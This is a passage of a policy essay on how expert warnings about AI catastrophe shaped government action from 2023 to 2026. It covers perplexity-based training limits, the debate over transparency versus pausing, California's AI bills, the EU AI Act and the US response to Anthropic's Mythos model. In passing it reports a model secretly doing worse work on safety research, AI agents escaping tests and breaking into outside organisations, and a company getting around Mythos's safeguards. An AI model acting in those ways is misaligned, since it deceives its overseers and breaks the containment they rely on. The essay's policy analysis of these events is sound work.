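The safety reports that the joint essay recommends are a milder version of the same idea. A developer would have to publish its own explanation of why a system is safe, and critics could look for flaws in it. Experts wouldn't need to agree on a mechanism beforehand, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer had answered the critics.

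### What should a limit measure?

Any limit on AI also needs a way to measure how close a system is to it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed one possible measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity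 mean better predictions.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear as the loss falls to between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a resulting proposal that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

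On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could relax as safety methods improved. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

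A limit on general capability, measured by perplexity, seems well suited to experts who agree only that AI catastrophe is plausible, because nobody has to predict which ability would be dangerous. But it works only if perplexity tracks whatever makes AI dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that it does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures. He pointed out that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. He argued that a limit based on the measure would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

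The last of these objections is serious. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was secretly doing worse work on safety research, and the problem had grown during reinforcement learning. If models pick up hidden aims at that stage, a limit that encourages companies to do more reinforcement learning could raise the risk of catastrophe. But the same limit could lower the risk if the danger comes mostly from the general ability that a model gains in the first stage of training. So even a limit designed for people who don't know what will go wrong depends on a belief about what causes the danger.

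Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-model frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit would at best stretch a year's progress over about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if companies could improve their models only in ways that don't lower perplexity.

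Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 per token. The second model looks much better, although both gave the word the same probability. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

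The two companies can fix the arithmetic without agreeing on how a catastrophe would happen. They will find it harder to decide how much reinforcement learning should count towards a limit, because that depends on where they think the danger comes from. Each has now published data that AI companies rarely share, and Pachocki did so knowing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

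### Are the agreed measures too weak?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2026 that governments worried about losing control of AI should start with transparency laws. He said these laws would produce the evidence for stricter rules later, whereas premature rules might be little more than "safety theater". In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim replied that this was far too slow if Amodei was right about the danger. Amodei expected extremely powerful AI in one or two years. But California had adopted a fairly light transparency law only almost three years after ChatGPT's release, so Hashim saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than a year.

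The best reply to Hashim is that evidence can stop a government from making a serious mistake. In the earlier invented example, a pause lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if haste is the main danger and raises it by 1 percentage point if careless rivals are. Suppose that a year of mandatory disclosure would reveal which danger is greater, and that the government would then pause only if it was haste. Let f be the fraction of the pause's benefit that would remain after the year's delay.

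An expert who thinks the haste account is 40 per cent likely expects a pause now to lower the risk by 0.2 points and a decision next year to lower it by 0.8 × f, where f is the share of the benefit that would remain after the delay. This expert should wait if f is more than a quarter. An expert who thinks the account is 80 per cent likely expects a reduction of 1.4 points from pausing now and 1.6 × f from waiting, so should wait only if f is more than seven eighths. If the powerful systems arrive before the evidence does, f could be close to zero, and both experts should prefer to pause now.

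"Transparency first" is a sound policy only for people who are unsure about the mechanism and think there is time. This put Amodei in an awkward position, because his timeline was short. Anthropic notes that he has since called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, which partly answers Hashim's complaint that his proposals were too timid.

The calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong during the year and that the evidence will be conclusive. Both sides of the resilience debate could fit the escape of OpenAI's agents into their existing views, and they may do the same with whatever companies disclose next. The joint essay says its authors are working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures is arriving. Those measurements would be far more useful to a minister than a longer list of incidents.

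Calls for evidence can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Bommasani makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a paper he wrote with 19 other scholars, including Narayanan. They want governments to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results.

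A government could reduce the danger of endless delay by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a stronger rule. Pachocki's proposal has this structure, since it would specify both a limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. A law could similarly make a failed audit stop a release automatically, without a three-year wait for another bill. Experts would have to agree on which findings should count as a failure. That is easier than agreeing on how AI might cause a catastrophe, but it requires much more agreement than accepting that a catastrophe is plausible.

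## What influence the consensus has had on governments since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held summits on advanced AI, set up institutes to test it and passed laws about it. Experts were warning of catastrophe throughout those years, but that doesn't show that their warnings caused governments to act. ChatGPT had also drawn voters' attention to AI, companies were lobbying hard, and the United States and China were competing for the lead.

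### From a one-sentence warning to a summit

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 had different results. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Frazier (2024) writes in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the letter got plenty of attention but did nothing to slow AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction asked for no particular measure. About a week later, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and he quoted the sentence in a speech shortly before the summit opened.

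At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned the international reports on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models.

Sunak's speech is good evidence that the experts' statement reached him, but he had other reasons to hold a summit. He wanted Britain to be a leader in AI, and ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story. The heads of the leading AI companies had also signed the statement, so he may have been listening to business leaders as much as to scientists. The statement probably influenced the summit's focus on catastrophe more than the decision to hold it.

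The comparison between the two appeals is also limited, because a six-month pause would have been much harder to obtain than a two-day meeting, even with every expert's support.

Catastrophe didn't stay at the top of the agenda for long. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance was dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". The warnings hadn't reached most politicians either. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, counts 40 members of the US Congress (about 7 per cent) who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. It finds only about three members who push for safety even when doing so hurts them.

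The same essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The author runs a think tank that briefs politicians about catastrophic risk, and has an interest in showing that others neglect it. A word search also misses people who describe the same danger in other terms, but different wording is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 518 to 15.

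### California's veto and the laws that followed

Experts had less influence over which measures governments chose. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta.

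Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The objection was about what makes an AI system dangerous, on which experts who agreed only that AI catastrophe was plausible had no common position.

However, Newsom's concern about small models probably wasn't decisive. A year later he signed another bill, SB 53, which also applies to models that take an enormous amount of computing power to train, so the same concern would have been a reason to veto it. The bigger difference was that SB 53 required much less of companies. It dropped the compulsory audits, but it makes large developers publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents. These include stolen models and losses of control, according to *The U.S. And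 China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. So lobbying, or the burden on an industry based largely in California, explains the veto at least as well as the experts' disagreement does.

Experts had more effect on the second bill, SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of them, co-led by Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are in the bill. Li, who had opposed the first bill, therefore helped shape the second, which is mainly meant to gather information and doesn't depend on one theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

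New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after obtaining changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The European Union went further. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators added such duties after ChatGPT appeared, although France, Germany and Italy wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Developers of the most capable models now have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, which companies can follow to comply, names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

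Lobbying can't easily explain these duties. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. Of 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Companies had far better access than scientists, yet they still became subject to binding rules. Their access may have weakened those rules, but we can't tell from the number of meetings.

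ChatGPT is the reason legislators wanted rules for general-purpose models at all. Expert warnings better explain why loss of control is on the list, since few voters were asking for that. This is probably the clearest case since 2023 of experts getting their least familiar worry into the rules. But the duties are mostly procedural. Companies must study the risk and say what they will do about it, and have a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

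### What survived the American reversal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI developers test their systems and report to the government, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he issued an order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In December 2025 he ordered a crackdown on state AI laws, which was expected to hit California hardest, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

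The American safety institute survived, but it lost the word "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

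This partly supports Adler and Haas's view that institutions preserve experts' influence. When the White House regained interest in testing in 2026, the country already had people who knew how to do it and companies that were used to cooperating. But the administration didn't put those experts in charge. Trump's June 2026 order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to the agency that houses CAISI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

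Government posts, which Haas expects to make experts' influence last, can be insecure under a hostile administration. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, became CAISI's director and lost the job within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

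The state laws lasted too, for a different reason. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) argues that a president can't block state laws with an executive order. The author is a critic of Trump's policy, but the basic point is sound, since an order directs federal agencies and doesn't repeal state laws. The agencies can still sue states or pressure them in other ways.

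In Europe, governments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months but didn't delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. This may be because the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses, while most of the developers of the largest models are American. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that worries about advanced AI lasted longer than worries about, for example, biased hiring software.

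### Does competition with China explain the failures?

Daniel Kalish's 2025 thesis, *Existential Risk* (which shares its title with Bostrom's paper), uses epistemic community theory to examine why AI safety experts failed to achieve lasting influence in the United States and China. It covers 2015 to 2024. Kalish finds that the AI safety community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition limited its impact. In the United States, early interest in safety rules under Biden gave way to political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate. China's government supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

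If Kalish is right, experts could agree on everything and still fail to influence policy, because each government fears that restraint would let the other get ahead. If thin agreement is to blame instead, experts fail because they can't tell a government what a restriction would achieve, and they would have more influence if they could, even during a race. Kalish's explanation implies that experts should look for ways to make rivals slow down together, while the other implies that they should find out how a catastrophe would happen.

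Comparing the United States with China can't show which explanation is better, because the two governments were rivals and the experts advising them shared only a thin consensus. Cases with only one of these conditions are more useful. Fierce rivals signed the 1972 treaty on missile defences after American experts had developed a shared theory, which counts against the idea that rivalry always stops experts from guiding policy. The European Union adopted its rules on the basis of fairly thin agreement, but it was further behind in the AI race and had less of a lead to lose, which supports Kalish. With only one case of each kind, the most we can conclude is that both explanations are probably partly true.

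An administration that doesn't want to regulate can more easily argue that "a pause would hand China the lead" when experts disagree about how much a pause would improve safety.

### How Mythos changed American policy

The events of 2026 partly test Kalish's explanation, because American policy changed while the rivalry with China continued. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Three days after its release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. By early May, the White House was considering a review of new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that many of the ideas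 had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said companies should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order a few hours before the ceremony. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Lawfare reports that Sacks warned Trump a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow the industry down. Kalish's theory fits this episode very well, but so does the simpler explanation that businessmen with access to the president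 changed his mind.

Twelve days later, however, Trump signed a similar order. It lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, down from up to 90 in the May draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the full text of the order, makes the scheme voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can hack. The order doesn't mention extinction, alignment or loss of control.

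The administration then went beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold back its latest models, without success (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't apply the rule selectively, so it cut off every customer. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

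The controls ended on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release and would work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That kind of alignment does not make a model safe, and even a perfectly obedient model could lack it.

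OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice, roughly as Sacks had warned. Three years of warnings about extinction had not led the American government to hold back any model, but within three months of the Mythos announcement it had held back the best models of two companies.

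### Other explanations for the change

The most obvious alternative explanation is the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, suspects that the president uses such powers against his enemies, though it accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. The feud may explain why Anthropic got a legal order while OpenAI got a request, but not why the administration restricted OpenAI's model at all.

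Voters may have had an influence too. GZERO Media cites polls in which only a minority viewed AI positively, and more people feared for their jobs. That gave Trump a reason to look tougher on AI companies. But voters were worried about jobs and data centres, and the June order dealt with neither.

Competition with China is harder to separate from the rest, because banning foreign users is also a way of competing with China. TechCentral.ie describes a group of "AI hawks" in the administration who wanted to keep the most powerful models out of Chinese hands. Experts should find it easiest to obtain safety measures that also help their country against a rival, as the June controls did. The same rivalry had worked against the longer review in May. So competition seems to influence which safety measures a government accepts, rather than blocking all of them.

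Experts still mattered. Technical staff at Anthropic showed what Mythos could do, and people at another company said they had got past its safeguards. Together they gave officials an account they could follow, in which an attacker gets past the safeguards, the model finds a flaw in a bank's software, and the attacker breaks in. The account also suggested a remedy, which was to restrict the model until someone had fixed the flaws. An official told Axios that the government wanted to keep Mythos locked down until its own defences were stronger. This reasoning is close to what Haas means by a causal belief.

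But the harm was not an AI catastrophe. A country can recover from attacks on its banks, and it already has agencies that deal with hackers. The Mythos episode therefore shows that American officials would act on a familiar danger when its mechanism is clear. It is weaker evidence that they would act to prevent extinction, even if experts agreed on how it would happen.

The secrecy of the new system may also limit what outside experts can contribute, because they can't easily criticise a threshold they haven't seen. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in mid-October.

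### Do the United States and China agree on the worst risks?

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report claiming that the major powers were converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation on a huge scale, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. The European code of practice lists nearly the same four.

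The GCSP article sets out the evidence of influence on governments. In May, Bessent said in a television interview that the United States and China would agree on rules to stop terrorists and similar groups from obtaining the most powerful AI. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill all single out systems trained with around 10²⁶ calculations. The Shanghai AI Lab tests models for extreme risks before releasing them, and Trump's June order provides for access to models before their release in the United States.

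These items differ in force and scope. South Korea has a law, but the American bill is a discussion draft, the Shanghai rule is a laboratory's own policy, and Trump's order is voluntary and covers hacking. Similar documents don't show that two governments would accept the same limits, or trust each other to keep them. The threshold is also far looser than supporters of a halt want. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations, while the governments are discussing extra scrutiny for systems trained with at least 100 times as many.

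Tanner and colleagues see a widening divide. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A few weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, the American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because countries can share a fear and still build rival organisations. Which fears they share matters more. Neither Washington nor Beijing has to give up much to keep AI away from terrorists, because both want to control who has it. But preventing a loss of control over AI might require each of them to restrain its own companies. The GCSP article acknowledges that this risk is the most disputed of the four and the hardest to define. According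 to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the G7's 2026 ministerial declaration included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control.

Participants at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that international forums were converging on a set of risks, partly because of two expert reports, the *International AI Safety Report* and the first report of the UN's scientific panel. But the panel's co-chairs, one of whom is Bengio, deliberately avoided recommending policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. This choice protects the panel's credibility and leaves governments to decide what to do about the shared list of risks.

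### Warnings or demonstrations

The main government actions since 2023 differ in what came just before them:

| Government action | What had just happened | Main danger it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | The extinction statement and the rise of ChatGPT | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control |
| US order on advanced models, June 2026 | Mythos proved able to find and exploit software flaws | Hacking |
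| US export controls, June 2026 | A company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards | Use by hostile foreigners |
| EU requests for information, October 2026 | AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations | Weak security and oversight at AI companies |

In these four cases, general warnings were followed by a meeting, while demonstrations were followed by governments using their powers over particular companies. So few cases can't prove much, and governments might have acted more forcefully by 2026 anyway, because AI was far more capable than in 2023. The American cases are more persuasive than the others because the same president who had abolished testing requirements in 2025 brought back a form of testing after seeing what one model could do.

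But demonstrations didn't always have this effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. The break-ins demonstrated loss of control more directly than Mythos had. Yet the main American response, on 29 September, was a voluntary accord with the industry and an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

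One possible reason is that no foreign adversary was to blame for the break-ins. Officials could respond to Mythos by keeping it from other countries, but stopping American AI agents from escaping would have required imposing rules on American companies, which Trump had always resisted.

The European Commission took a different approach because it already had a law to use. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office asked the two companies for information about the break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bloomberg has reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has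 confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it found that they had broken the rules, it could fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales.

The European case is stronger evidence than the American one that general warnings influence policy. Legislators agreed on the rules for advanced models in 2023, long before any agent had escaped, on the basis of fairly general worries about what such models might do. Without those rules, the AI Office would have had no power to demand answers in 2026. The earlier warnings therefore helped to give officials the power they used once a demonstration had prompted them to act.

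However, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act also has a gap in incident reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses, but not for the general-purpose models inside them.

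An exemption for research makes sense if the danger begins when a company releases a model to the public, but much less if a model can escape from the laboratory before then. Experts who feared a loss of control had warned of this for years, but legislators who had heard only that advanced AI was dangerous would have had no reason to think that testing was dangerous too.
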